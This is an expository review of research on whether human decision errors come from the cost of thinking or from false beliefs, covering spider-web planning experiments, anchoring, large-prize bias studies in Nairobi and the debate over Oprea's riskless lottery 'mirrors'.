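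If gathering evidence is tiring, people should stop sooner. Drugowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work that equated this effort with losing 0.1 to 0.2 points per second. At 0.2, the best threshold in the example falls from 0.33 to about 0.28. So the effort of thinking, the usual resource-rational explanation for poor decisions, predicts the opposite of what most of these experiments found. It fits the hasty participants in the multisensory task better, although their thresholds were too low even after Drugowitsch and colleagues allowed for it.

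The effects of disliking effort and disliking errors can also cancel out. If someone dislikes each second of looking as much as losing 0.2 points, and each error as much as losing 0.4 points, her best threshold is 0.33, the same as for a person who cares only about points. So the top earners in Bogacz and colleagues' experiments may have cared about effort and mistakes, even though their behavior matched reward-seeking almost exactly.

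**Learning.** Looking longer can also help a person earn more later, if it teaches them to see the dots better. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* followed rats through the whole course of learning a perceptual task and extended the drift-diffusion model so that the drift rate improves with experience. In this model, response times that earn less at first can bring more total reward because the animal learns faster. The rats' strategies came close to maximizing their total reward over the learning period, and their response times changed with how much they still had to learn.

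This explanation fits Balci and colleagues' participants well, since they were most careful in the first sessions and their perception improved over the following ones. Their early care could be worthwhile only because they knew they would return for many more sessions. But their caution would also have faded if they had been correcting false beliefs about the task, caring less about errors or getting bored. Unlike these alternatives, the learning account predicts that people will take less care when they know that the session is their last or that practice won't help them. The human experiments covered here didn't test this prediction, because they didn't vary what people had left to learn or how long they could use what they learned.

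## Can the cost of thinking be measured by watching how people plan?

In the dot task, researchers can see when a person stops looking but not what she does until then, so many motives can explain her timing. They would learn more if they could watch each step of her thinking and charge her for it. Psychologists have built a planning game that comes close to this, called *Mouselab-MDP* (MDP stands for Markov decision process).

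The player guides a cartoon spider along the threads of a web until it reaches the edge. Each place in the web holds a gain or a loss, hidden at first, and the spider collects whatever lies on its route. Before moving, the player can click on a place to see what it holds, but for each click she loses points or has to wait a few seconds. A click stands for one step of planning, in which she imagines being at a place and works out what it would be worth. In one version the spider has only eight possible routes, but the player could click on the places in more than 2.7 billion orders. Researchers can therefore learn far more about how she plans from her clicks than from her final choice, which is all that Jacob and colleagues had when they estimated chess players' budgets.

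### When one more click pays

Deciding what to think about next is itself a sequential decision, so the mathematics of Markov decision processes applies to it. In this *metalevel* problem, the state $b$ is everything the player has uncovered so far. She can open another place or stop planning and move. A click costs her $\lambda$, and stopping earns her the expected total of the route that looks best:

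$$Q(b,\text{stop}) = \max_{\text{routes}} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{route}} E[R_i \mid b], \qquad Q(b,\text{open } i) = -\lambda + E\Big[\max_{c}\, Q(b',c)\Big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward at place $i$, $b'$ is what she will know after opening it, and $c$ ranges over everything she could do next, including stopping. In Griffiths and colleagues' formula, the value of computation covered only a single stretch of thinking. This version also includes the further thinking that a result may prompt.

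Suppose there are only two routes, with one hidden reward on each, equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. If the player moves without looking, she expects to earn 0. If she opens one route, half the time she finds a gain, which is 7.5 on average, and takes it. Otherwise she takes the other route, which is worth 0 on average. The click therefore raises her expected earnings to 3.75, and it pays if $\lambda$ is lower than that. Whether she should open the other route too depends on what she found:

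| Reward on the first route | Expected earnings if she stops | Expected earnings if she opens the other route | Gain from the second click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| −5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a click costs 1 point, she should open the second route after a 5 or a −5 and stop after a 10 or a −10, because then nothing on the other route could make her regret her choice. If a click costs 2 points, she should stop after one click whatever she finds.

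### Do people open the right places?

In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had 95 people play 25 webs each. The researchers told players that every place held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, and quizzed them on this. Players could open only places next to the start or next to one they had already opened, and each click meant a three-second wait.

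The researchers computed the best way to plan for each possible value of $\lambda$ and compared it with 48 simpler strategies. These combined three orders of search (finish one route before starting another, look at every first step before any second step, or follow the most promising route) with rules for cutting the search short, such as stopping after finding a route that is good enough.

Players earned 0.92 points less per web than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They clicked on a route with the highest expected value 82% of the time. The data also confirmed a less obvious prediction of the theory, that players who click a lot stick less to the most promising route. Someone who minds clicking less can hold out for an excellent route, and a fresh route is more likely to turn out excellent than a moderately good one.

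Overall, the resource-rational model predicted clicks left out of the fitting better than the rival strategies did. The result was closer for individual players, with the model describing 45 people best, some version of following the most promising route 41, and other strategies 9. In this web, following the most promising route earns almost as much as the best plan, so the two are hard to tell apart.

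In a second experiment with 298 people, Callaway and colleagues changed where the large rewards could be. When the large rewards were at the first step of each route, it was best to check all the first steps. When they were at the last step, it was best to follow one route to its end, and when they could be anywhere, it was best to follow the most promising route. Each group searched in the way that suited its web. In a third experiment, players could open any place at any time, and when the large rewards were at the far end, players tended to look there first and work backward. No single rule matches all this behavior. But in the second experiment's group whose large rewards could be anywhere, a rule of following the most promising route and stopping once that route was far enough ahead predicted clicks better than the resource-rational model.

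These results are strong evidence about the order in which people plan, but much weaker evidence about how much they plan. The researchers fitted $\lambda$ to each player's clicks, so a player who clicks very little gets a high $\lambda$. A good fit can therefore show that the player chose well which places to open, but not that they opened a sensible number.

Players also departed from the model. When deciding whether to stop planning, they gave too little weight to the gap between the best route and the second-best. They also preferred to consider places in the order the spider would reach them. When they could open any place and the large rewards could be anywhere, 92% of their clicks were on places whose predecessor they had already opened, compared with 76% for the best planning strategy. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel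 prices. Their preference for planning in travel order was so strong that the resource-rational model described their behavior less well than a simpler strategy did unless the model included that preference.

Players of the spider game lost hardly any points by thinking forward. Callaway and colleagues suggest that thinking forward may be easier than thinking backward, because people can directly imagine where an action leads, whereas to think backward they have to work out which action could have led to a given place. If so, some steps of thinking take more effort than others, and a single $\lambda$ per person is too simple.

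### Estimating the inner cost

Suppose a click in the two-route game costs 1 point, and a player opens one route, finds a 5 and stops. Opening the first route was worth 3.75 points to her and opening the second would have been worth 1.25, so the total cost of a click to her must lie between those amounts. Subtracting the 1-point charge leaves an inner cost between 0.25 and 2.75 points. If she had opened the second route too, her inner cost would be at most 0.25 points. The commuter's choices revealed only a ratio between what she values and what thinking costs her, but here the analyst can measure the cost of thinking in points.

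Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the costs of planning*, extended this reasoning to whole webs by applying Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to clicks instead of moves. The analyst knows the rewards in the web and infers what each step of planning costs the player. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, splits the inner cost into five parts, each with a weight that can differ from person to person:

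- general effort, which is the same for every click
- depth, which grows with the number of steps between the start and the place
- the distance the cursor has to travel
- a surcharge for opening a place before the one that leads to it
- a surcharge for opening a place before the ones it leads to

Felso assumes that players choose among clicks by softmax, using an approximation of the metalevel values for someone with those costs.

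Felso had 122 people play 40 webs, where each click lost them 1 point, and fitted models to their clicks on the last 20. For the group as a whole, the model with all five costs explained the clicks far better than any model with fewer. But when Felso let the model differ from person to person, simple models did better. A model with only the distance cost described 19% of people best, one with only general effort described 16%, and the full model described 1%. The distance cost is the work of moving the mouse, so the most common "planning cost" was not a cost of thinking.

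In simulations, Felso judged that the method recovered the weights well enough to use. In a harder test that imposed known planning costs on people, the method reliably recovered the depth weight for about 70% of them. In a later study, the weights did not predict how people described their own planning in questionnaires, or their psychiatric symptoms, although Felso found some small correlations in exploratory analyses. The questionnaires may partly explain this, since people do not always judge accurately how much they plan.

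Felso and colleagues suggested that the difficulty of looking further ahead might explain both acting without planning and *present bias*, the neglect of later consequences. In the web that Felso used, it explains acting without planning much more easily. Gains and losses were at most 4 points near the start and either 24 or 48 at the edge. By Felso's approximation, opening a near place first is worth 1.5 points and opening a far one is worth 18. After the 1-point price and a depth cost of $w$ per step, the near place is worth $0.5 - w$ and the far one $17 - 3w$. The near place looks better only if $w$ is above 8.25, but once $w$ passes 5.67 neither is worth opening. So as $w$ rises, a player with no other costs and no noise goes straight from opening far places to opening none. To prefer near places, she would need something else, such as a surcharge of more than 16.5 points for skipping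 ahead.

The method assumes that players have settled on a strategy, which is roughly true, since about half of them never changed theirs in the last 20 webs and 86% used at most three. It also assumes that they look only one click ahead, choosing each click as if they had to move right after it. Felso chose this approximation partly because earlier work had found that it described people well in a simpler task. But Callaway and colleagues found that it predicted their players poorly, and one of their webs shows why. A route there began with four rewards of 1 or −1 and ended with either 20 or −40. Each click uses 1 point, and opening the first place is worth only half a point by itself, so a planner who looks one click ahead never starts. Opening the whole route uses 5 points and is worth about 13. Looking one click ahead does less harm in Felso's web, where players could go straight to the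 far places.

The method assumes that players know which rewards are possible at each step. Felso did not tell them this, and fitted only the later webs, reasoning that players would have learned the possible rewards by then.

### Learning how much to plan

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, tested whether people adjust how much they plan based on the costs and benefits of planning. They assigned 208 people to four groups and had each person play 35 webs. Rewards ranged from −1000 to 100 points in two groups and from −6 to 6 in the other two. A click cost 1 or 5 points.

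| Rewards | Price of a click | Average clicks per web | Trend over the 35 webs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rising |
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rising |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Falling |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Falling |

People planned more when more was at stake, and they responded to the price of a click when it mattered. With small rewards, a click can raise the expected score by at most 2 points, the average gain from a reward the player is free to refuse. Someone who knows how large the rewards can be should therefore never click at a price of 5. Players in that group started out clicking and gradually stopped.

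Participants probably clicked as much as they did on their early webs because they didn't yet know how small the rewards were. An analyst who fitted a cost to those webs would instead conclude that they enjoyed clicking and valued each click at 3 points or more. He and colleagues also excluded 15 people who never clicked, because they took this to mean that those people had done no planning, although never clicking is the best policy in one of the four groups. Some of the 15 may not have been paying attention, but excluding them all removes the people with the highest apparent cost of planning.

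To find out how people learn to plan, He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, fitted 86 models to data from 382 people in this experiment and an earlier one. Models in which people adjust their strategy slightly after each web, toward whatever has just worked well, were the best fit for 41% of them. Models in which people learn the value of each kind of click were the best fit for 20%, and models in which people form mental habits for 6%. For the remaining third, the best fit was a model with no learning.

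These studies give some support to Lieder and Griffiths's claim that learning finds good strategies, since within half an hour people got better at choosing how much to plan. But gradual learning also makes the cost of thinking harder to measure. Someone who is still improving may be far from her best strategy when the experiment ends, and a method that assumes she has reached it will wrongly count the gap as a cost of thinking.

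### High cost or low expectations

A player who stops early may find planning costly or may expect little from it. In the two-route game, suppose she has found a 5 and a click costs 1 point. Opening the other route helps only if it holds a 10, which would earn her 5 more points. If she knows the chance of a 10 is one in four, the click is worth 1.25 points on average, and she stops only if her inner cost is above 0.25. But if she thinks the chance is one in six, the click seems worth only 0.83 points, and she stops even if her inner cost is zero. An analyst who assumes she knows the odds will report an inner cost in both cases.

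The same goes for players who look only at near places. If they know where the large rewards are, Felso's model can explain their clicks only with a depth cost of more than 16.5 points. If they think all places hold similar rewards, a fraction of a point is enough, because every click then seems equally valuable and near places are slightly easier to think about. The false belief is the simpler explanation. After the last web, Felso asked players which rewards were possible at each step, so one could check whether the players who clicked near the start were the ones who answered wrongly.

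False beliefs about rewards are less of a worry in Callaway and colleagues' first experiment because players had passed a quiz on the odds. But a player may still doubt that she will make good use of what she uncovers, and that doubt reduces her clicks just as effort would. The researchers varied both the price of a click and the rewards, but each person saw only one combination. Their design could therefore show that groups respond sensibly, but it could not separate doubt from effort for any individual.

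### Which trees reveal the most?

Some webs don't reveal how people differ. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) ask which webs, or trees of hidden rewards, would reveal the most about two limits of a planner. One is its *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead it thinks (one, two or three). The other is its memory, the number of opened rewards it can hold (two or five) before it forgets the oldest.

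For each tree $\xi$, they estimate how much a batch of recorded clicks $D$ would reduce the uncertainty $U$ about the limits $\theta$:

$$\text{gain}(\xi) = U(\theta) - E_D\big[U(\theta \mid D, \xi)\big]$$

All the planners are simulated, and the program that infers their limits uses the same model that produced the clicks. Each place held −4, −2, 2 or 4 points and led to two others, and each click deducted 1 point. The table shows the results when the program inferred both limits. With six possible combinations of limits, complete certainty would be a gain of 1.79 nats of information.

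| Levels in the tree | Gain (nats) | Both limits identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 88% |

The two-level tree is uninformative, for a reason that can be seen in the two-route game. With these smaller rewards, the first click is worth 1.5 points and a second is never worth more than 0.5, so how far ahead a planner thinks and how much it remembers make no difference.

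Dubey and colleagues conclude that no tree is best for every purpose. Their most convincing evidence is that the five-level tree revealed the most information in total for five of the six kinds of planner, but the three-level tree revealed the most per click for four of the six, which matters because people get tired. The evidence is weaker for the case where only the horizon was unknown. A six-level tree was expected to reveal the most information there, but in one test it misidentified one of the three horizons while the five-level tree identified all three. In another test, both trees identified all three.

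They also report that the two-level tree identifies one kind of planner perfectly, and take this as a sign that small trees can reveal simple strategies. But that tree leaves all six kinds equally probable. A program that always names the same kind will be right about that kind and wrong about the other five, which presumably explains the 17%.

Like the results from Wu and colleagues' simulated foragers, these results show what researchers could recover if people planned as assumed. Every simulated planner also knew the possible rewards and had no mental cost beyond the charge for each click. The study therefore doesn't show which tree would distinguish someone who finds thinking costly from someone who is misinformed.

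### Are clicks thoughts?

Clicking reveals information, but planning also requires the player to add up the rewards along each route, compare the totals and remember them. The screen removes the need to remember, and the models assume that adding and comparing are effortless and perfect. If comparing routes takes effort, that might explain why Callaway and colleagues' players paid too little attention to how far the best route was ahead of the others.

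Part of the measured cost may also come from waiting rather than thinking. In the same experiment, people earned about $10.50 an hour on average, with every two points worth one cent. If a player valued her time at that rate, each three-second wait would cost her about 1.75 points, almost half of the 3.75 points at which planning stops being worthwhile. An experimenter who deducts points for each click knows exactly what the click costs the player, but one who imposes a wait does not.

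However, Callaway and colleagues point out that their players followed the most promising route, as people seem to do in a two-player board game where researchers see only the moves. Players also kept thinking forward when the task gave them no reason to, which suggests that they were using their ordinary planning habits.

Researchers have also found signs of a planning cost without using clicks. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, showed 50 people 50 small mazes and timed how long they took to make their first move. In their model, the cost of a plan is how far its actions differ from random ones, and people plan in detail only the parts of the maze that matter for the next move. The cost that the model predicted for each maze explained 12% of the differences in average thinking time between mazes, while the number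 of places that a standard search algorithm had to examine explained 0.3%. Ho and colleagues did not adjust the model's cost weight to fit the response times, so 12% is a real but modest success. But response times don't measure how many points a person would give up to avoid thinking.

*Planning complexity registers as a cost in metacontrol* reports related evidence from a task that people learn by trial and error. People relied more on habit in a version of the task that demanded more planning, even though both versions offered the same rewards for accuracy. A difference in payoffs therefore can't explain the shift, but people could have believed that planning would succeed less often in the harder version.

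Eye movements could show what people consider when looking takes almost no effort. Callaway and colleagues propose tracking people's eyes on a display that shows the rewards but not how the places connect, so that people have to plan from memory. The model would then have to account for what people forget and what they get wrong about the map.

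## Which experiments separate limited computation from false beliefs?

A player of the spider game may stop clicking early because planning tires her or because she expects to gain little from it. Watching her play for longer won't show which explanation is right, so the experimenter has to change something that would matter much more under one than under the other.

The coin-toss model of the commuter, in which she drifts toward a fifty-fifty choice unless she makes an effort, shows what there is to change. Let $S$ be the stakes, $\hat d$ how much better she believes the right option is per unit of stakes, and $L$ her cost of thinking per nat. The share $x$ of occasions on which she chooses the right option then satisfies

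$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{S\,\hat d}{L}$$

A larger prize raises $S$, a clearer display lowers $L$, and true information changes $\hat d$. If she believes the right option is better, a larger prize makes her choose it more often. If she believes it is worse, $\hat d$ is negative and a larger prize makes her choose it less often, because she takes more care to choose the option she thinks is better. If she sees no difference between the options, the prize has no effect.

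Experimenters can use other methods besides varying prizes and information. The table gives what each account would predict if it alone explained the behavior.

| What the experimenter does | If thinking is costly | If a belief is false | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the stakes | Fewer errors, longer thinking | The same errors, or more consistent ones | Errors also persist if people have reached the limit of their ability |
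| Allows more time | Fewer errors, if time was short | No change | People may stop at the same point anyway |
| Adds a mental load, such as digits to remember | More errors | Little change | The load can also keep a person from recalling a fact she knows |
| Simplifies the display | Fewer errors | No change | A simpler display may reveal a fact people didn't know |
| Gives true information | Little change | Fewer errors | People have to read it, believe it and use it, and it may also save them work |
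| Gives feedback | Little change once people have settled on a strategy | Errors fade as the belief improves | Practice also makes the task easier |
| Asks people what they believe | Correct answers | Wrong answers that match the errors | The question may prompt thinking that people skip when they choose |
| Sets a new task with the same rules | Errors where the new task is hard | Errors wherever the belief applies, even in easy tasks | People may not notice that the rules are the same |

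### A bonus and a disclosure

Three commuters each took the fast road on 73% of days. Observing these choices alone cannot distinguish the commuters, but offering them a cash bonus and telling them the truth about traffic can. Each commuter believes the fast road is clear with probability $q$ and values a minute at $w$ dollars. The fast road saves 10 minutes when it is clear, and it is always clear.

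| $q$ | $w$ | $L$ | Fast road now | With a known bonus of 5 dollars | After learning that the road is always clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 73% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 73% | 82% | 88% |

A driver's log-odds of taking the fast road start at $10qw/L = 1$, where $q$ is the probability she assigns to the road being clear, $w$ is what a minute is worth to her in dollars, and $L$ is her cost of thinking. A 5 dollar bonus for taking that road adds $5/L$, which is 0.5 if $L$ is 10 and 0.25 if $L$ is 20. The observer knows what the bonus is worth, so he can work out $L$ from the size of the change. If she learns that the road is always clear, $q$ becomes 1 and her log-odds become $10w/L$. With $L$ at 10, they stay at 1 if a minute is worth one dollar to her and rise to 2 if it is worth two.

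If $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_I$ are her log-odds at the start, with the bonus, and with the information but no bonus, the full solution is

$$L = \frac{5}{\lambda_B - \lambda_0}, \qquad w = \frac{L\,\lambda_I}{10}, \qquad q = \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_I}$$

The last equation contains neither $L$ nor $w$, so the experimenter can recover her belief from the information alone. The experimenter needs the bonus only to express her values and her cost of thinking in dollars.

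The solution assumes that she knows about the bonus and values it like any other money. She must not take it as a hint that the city considers the fast road better, since that would also change $q$. She has to believe the statement about traffic and remember it without effort, and her cost of thinking must not change. The cost must also be the coin-toss kind, because with Shannon's cost the commuters in the top two rows, who know that the fast road is always clear, would never take the slow one.

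This also assumes that she doesn't care about the river. If the view from the slow road is worth $v$ dollars to her, there are four unknowns and only three measurements. The city could get a fourth measurement by opening a lane that raises the saving to 20 minutes and telling her about it. Her log-odds would rise by $10w/L$, which gives $w$ once the bonus has revealed $L$, and $v$ can then be calculated.

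Even if all this holds, the test can take a long time. An observer who already knew her starting share exactly would need about 800 mornings for an 80% chance of telling 82% from 78%. Paying her 20 dollars to take the *slow* road would work much better. Her share of fast days would fall to 27% if $L$ is 10 and to 50% if $L$ is 20, and about 35 mornings would be enough.

### Charging people for time and for mistakes

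Anchoring is the best-known error that researchers have tried to change with prices. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. When people then estimated how many there were, their answers stayed close to the irrelevant number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust too little. On the resource-rational account, each adjustment takes time, and people stop when the next one isn't worth the time.

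Questions about Africa also depend on what people know, so a wrong answer may reflect ignorance as much as haste. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) therefore gave everyone the same information in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten earlier departure times, then predicted when a man who had just reached the stop would get on a bus. They lost either no points or 30 points for each second of thinking, and either no points or 10 points for each unit of error, and everyone went through all four combinations. The analysis covered 24 people in an experiment where participants made their own first guesses, and 43 in another where they first answered whether the man would leave before or after a suggested time.

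Lieder and colleagues measured how far people's predictions moved from their estimated starting point toward the correct answer.

| Charge for time | Charge for errors | Adjustment from own first guess | Adjustment from a suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when errors were expensive and less when time was expensive. A false belief about the buses would have led to the same errors whatever errors and time cost, so at least part of the error depended on how long people chose to think. The amounts were tiny. In the first experiment, a perfect prediction earned one cent.

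The percentages are a poor measure of anchoring. The computer drew each "correct" departure time at random from the times that were still possible, so nobody could have known it. Even a perfect forecaster would predict something near the typical delay, and would seem to have stopped adjusting partway whenever the bus was very early or very late. The effect of the suggested times also seems too small to match the percentages. In Lieder and colleagues' example, the buses were 20 minutes apart, and so were the two suggested times, but people who saw the later one predicted departures only 2 minutes later on average. If the other routes were similar, the suggestion shifted predictions by about a tenth of the gap, far less than the 70% that the table seems to show for the block without charges.

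The differences between blocks are more trustworthy because the buses behaved the same way in every block. But Lieder and colleagues used only two levels of each charge. They acknowledge that people may switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating, which would fit the data even if people don't finely balance time against accuracy.

### A month's income for the right answer

If people make mistakes because thinking isn't worth the effort, a large enough prize should make it worthwhile. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings for a correct answer. The larger prize was more than the median student's monthly income.

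They chose four well-known errors that don't depend on taste:

- In the base-rate problems, students estimated how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Only 1% of women screened have it, and the right answer is about 8%, but most people answer far too high.
- In the card problems, they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "even numbers are always green on the back".
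- In the reflection test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- In the anchoring task, they computed an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth, said whether a quantity was above or below it, and then estimated the quantity.

| Task | Seconds per question, small prize | Extra seconds, large prize | Correct, small prize | Change with large prize (percentage points) |
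|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 157 | 56 | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 303 | 142 | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 369 | 191 | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card rule, abstract | 175 | 52 | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card rule, as a drinking age in a bar | 106 | 29 | 59% | +2.8 |

Students spent about 40% longer thinking when the prize was large, but their performance showed a statistically reliable improvement only on the reflection test. Gains of more than 3 or 4 points are very unlikely on the two abstract problems, while the estimates for the versions with a diagram or a bar are less precise, and a gain of 14 to 18 points is still possible there. Most of the 68 researchers and economics students who forecast the results expected the prize to help more than it did.

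These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that students found more thinking too much trouble. No student used all of the 100 minutes allowed, yet Enke and colleagues report that students who spent one more minute on a problem were about one percentage point more likely to solve it. If the extra minute caused that gain, it was worth about 65 shillings on average to a student playing for the large prize, since only one of the two questions counted for payment. That is 3,900 shillings an hour, about a third of a month's income.

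So either an extra minute achieved less than that, or the students didn't know what it could achieve. Extra time may do little, because students who spend longer may simply be better at the problems. But students may also have misjudged what more thinking could achieve, since someone who is sure of a wrong answer sees no reason to keep thinking, whatever the prize. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence in their answers to the reflection test and the card problems at 6.2 on average, although only 39% of the reflection test answers and 14% of the abstract card answers were right. The large prize hardly changed these ratings.

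Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. The exception supports this, because a person can check without any new idea that a ball for 10 and a bat for 110 cost too much together.

Based on their own anchoring results, Enke and colleagues also reject the model that Lieder and colleagues tested. A student whose arbitrary number was 10 higher gave an estimate 4.9 higher with the small prize and 5.1 higher with the large one. This is evidence against the model, since making the prize a hundred times larger should have reduced anchoring more than a cent per bus did. But the margin of error is wide enough that the large prize could have reduced the figure to 3.5. The students were also estimating quantities such as how long light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Someone who has never learned this has little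 to reason from, whereas Lieder and colleagues' participants had ten departure times to consult. The two studies are consistent if incentives mainly help people who have the facts and a workable method.

### Lotteries without the risk

Choices about risk may also reflect a person's values, since someone who refuses a good bet may dislike uncertainty. People tend to pay too much for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large chance, and their attitude to risk tends to reverse for losses. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size. *Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains these patterns by how people weigh probabilities and losses, and many economists treat these weights as part of people's preferences.

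Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns persist when there is no risk. Each lottery consisted of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars and 10 empty, and the participant received the contents of one random box. The lottery's "mirror" showed the same boxes but paid their average for certain, in this case 22.50 dollars. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person thinks of risk.

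The 184 participants in the main experiment made much the same mistakes with the mirrors as with the lotteries. The pattern of overpaying and underpaying was 97% as strong with the mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when an object is hard to value, and that policy should not treat them as preferences.

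The mirrors rule out a taste for risk as the cause of the mistakes people made with them, but they don't rule out a false belief, because participants may have thought the mirrors were lotteries. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues raised this objection in 2025, and Simonsohn explained it on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Banki and colleagues also found that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for a 10% chance of 25 dollars than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

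Careless answers alone can produce the disputed pattern. Someone who picks amounts at random between 0 and 25 dollars will pay 12.50 on average both for a 10% chance of 25 dollars, which is worth 2.50, and for a 90% chance, which is worth 22.50. She will therefore seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. She will do this with both lotteries and mirrors, so a few careless participants could create the correlation between the two.

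Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were training, that participants corrected themselves as they went along, and that excluding people for one wrong answer is too strict. He also shows that among participants with no wrong answers, the *average* valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between valuations of mirrors and lotteries remains about as strong in this group.

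Both sets of numbers can be right. If one person in five answers at random and everyone else values the 10% mirror at exactly 2.50, the median is 2.50 and the average is 4.50. The median then shows that most people who understood the mirrors could value them, which counts against the idea that averaging the boxes is too hard. The average shows that some people still made mistakes, but it doesn't show why. Even among participants who made no mistakes in the training, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

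Oprea ran another version with university students, prizes five times as large and more thorough training. The patterns were weaker than before in lotteries and weaker still in mirrors, where the extra weight on losses was 54% as strong as in lotteries. He takes this as support for bounded rationality. But the prizes, training and participants all changed together, so the weaker patterns could reflect more effort, a better grasp of the rules or both.

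In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to try to distinguish those who misunderstand their options or the consequences from those who understand them but fail to find the best option. This is close to the distinction between false beliefs and limited computation. They tested whether participants understood each task, and in some treatments prominently reminded participants that a task involved no risk.

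When participants were not confused, two standard patterns, aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, largely disappeared from the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. In the common ratio effect, people switch from a safer lottery to a riskier one when the experimenter scales down the chances of winning in both by the same factor. This is strong evidence that a false belief about the rules caused most of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices in these two patterns.

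Bernheim and colleagues found many wrong choices in riskless tasks that participants seemed to understand, so correct beliefs about the task were apparently not enough to prevent errors. Limited computation is a natural explanation for those errors. However, a comprehension test covers only what the experimenter thought to ask, so some of the errors may come from misunderstandings that nobody tested.

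### Asking people how sure they are

Another approach tests whether people suspect their own mistakes. Someone who has taken a mental shortcut may suspect that her answer is inaccurate, while someone who acts on a false belief she has never questioned should feel sure.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) measured *cognitive uncertainty*, people's suspicion that their own decision is not the best one, by asking them how likely they thought this was. According to Oprea, they also deliberately made problems more complicated. They found that cognitive uncertainty helps explain distorted probabilities, errors in forming expectations and failures to update beliefs correctly.

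One explanation is that people who don't trust their own calculation lean toward a default. Suppose a person correctly calculates the expected value of a 10% chance of $25, but gives that figure a weight of 0.7 and a default of $12.50 a weight of 0.3. She will pay $5.50 for a lottery worth $2.50, and $19.50 for a 90% chance worth $22.50. She shows the familiar pattern of overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones, without any taste for risk. In Oprea's experiment, people who doubted their own choices also showed the patterns more strongly, in both lotteries and mirrors.

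This explanation combines the limited-computation and false-belief accounts. When a calculation is noisy, it makes sense to rely partly on a default, as long as the default suits the problem. But a default of 12.50 for every lottery works like a prior that ignores the stated odds, and a person who doesn't adjust it is acting on something close to a false belief.

Low confidence also has other causes. Bernheim and colleagues often found that participants reported it because they were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, or because they liked both options about equally. Neither reason implies that a person thinks she has chosen badly. The confidence method also gave the opposite result from the mirror method, because it flagged the choices of people who did *not* show the standard patterns. High confidence doesn't prove that a belief is correct either, as the Nairobi students who were sure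 of their answers show. A confidence rating is therefore weak evidence by itself, and is more useful alongside a question about what the person thinks the rules or the facts are.

### Frictions and mental gaps

Enke and colleagues connect their findings to a distinction that the economists Benjamin Handel and Joshua Schwartzstein reviewed in 2018. A *friction* is anything that makes information hard to get or use, such as the time it takes to compare insurance plans, and it can make ignoring the information reasonable. A *mental gap* is a wrong or missing understanding of the problem that keeps a person from seeing how the information would help her. Frictions belong to the limited-computation account, and many mental gaps are false beliefs.

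A gap can exist even when a person has all the facts, because they may be using the wrong method. The Nairobi students had the 1% cancer rate on the screen, but many of them presumably didn't see that it mattered. Explaining why it mattered would therefore have helped more than a larger prize or a reminder of the rate.

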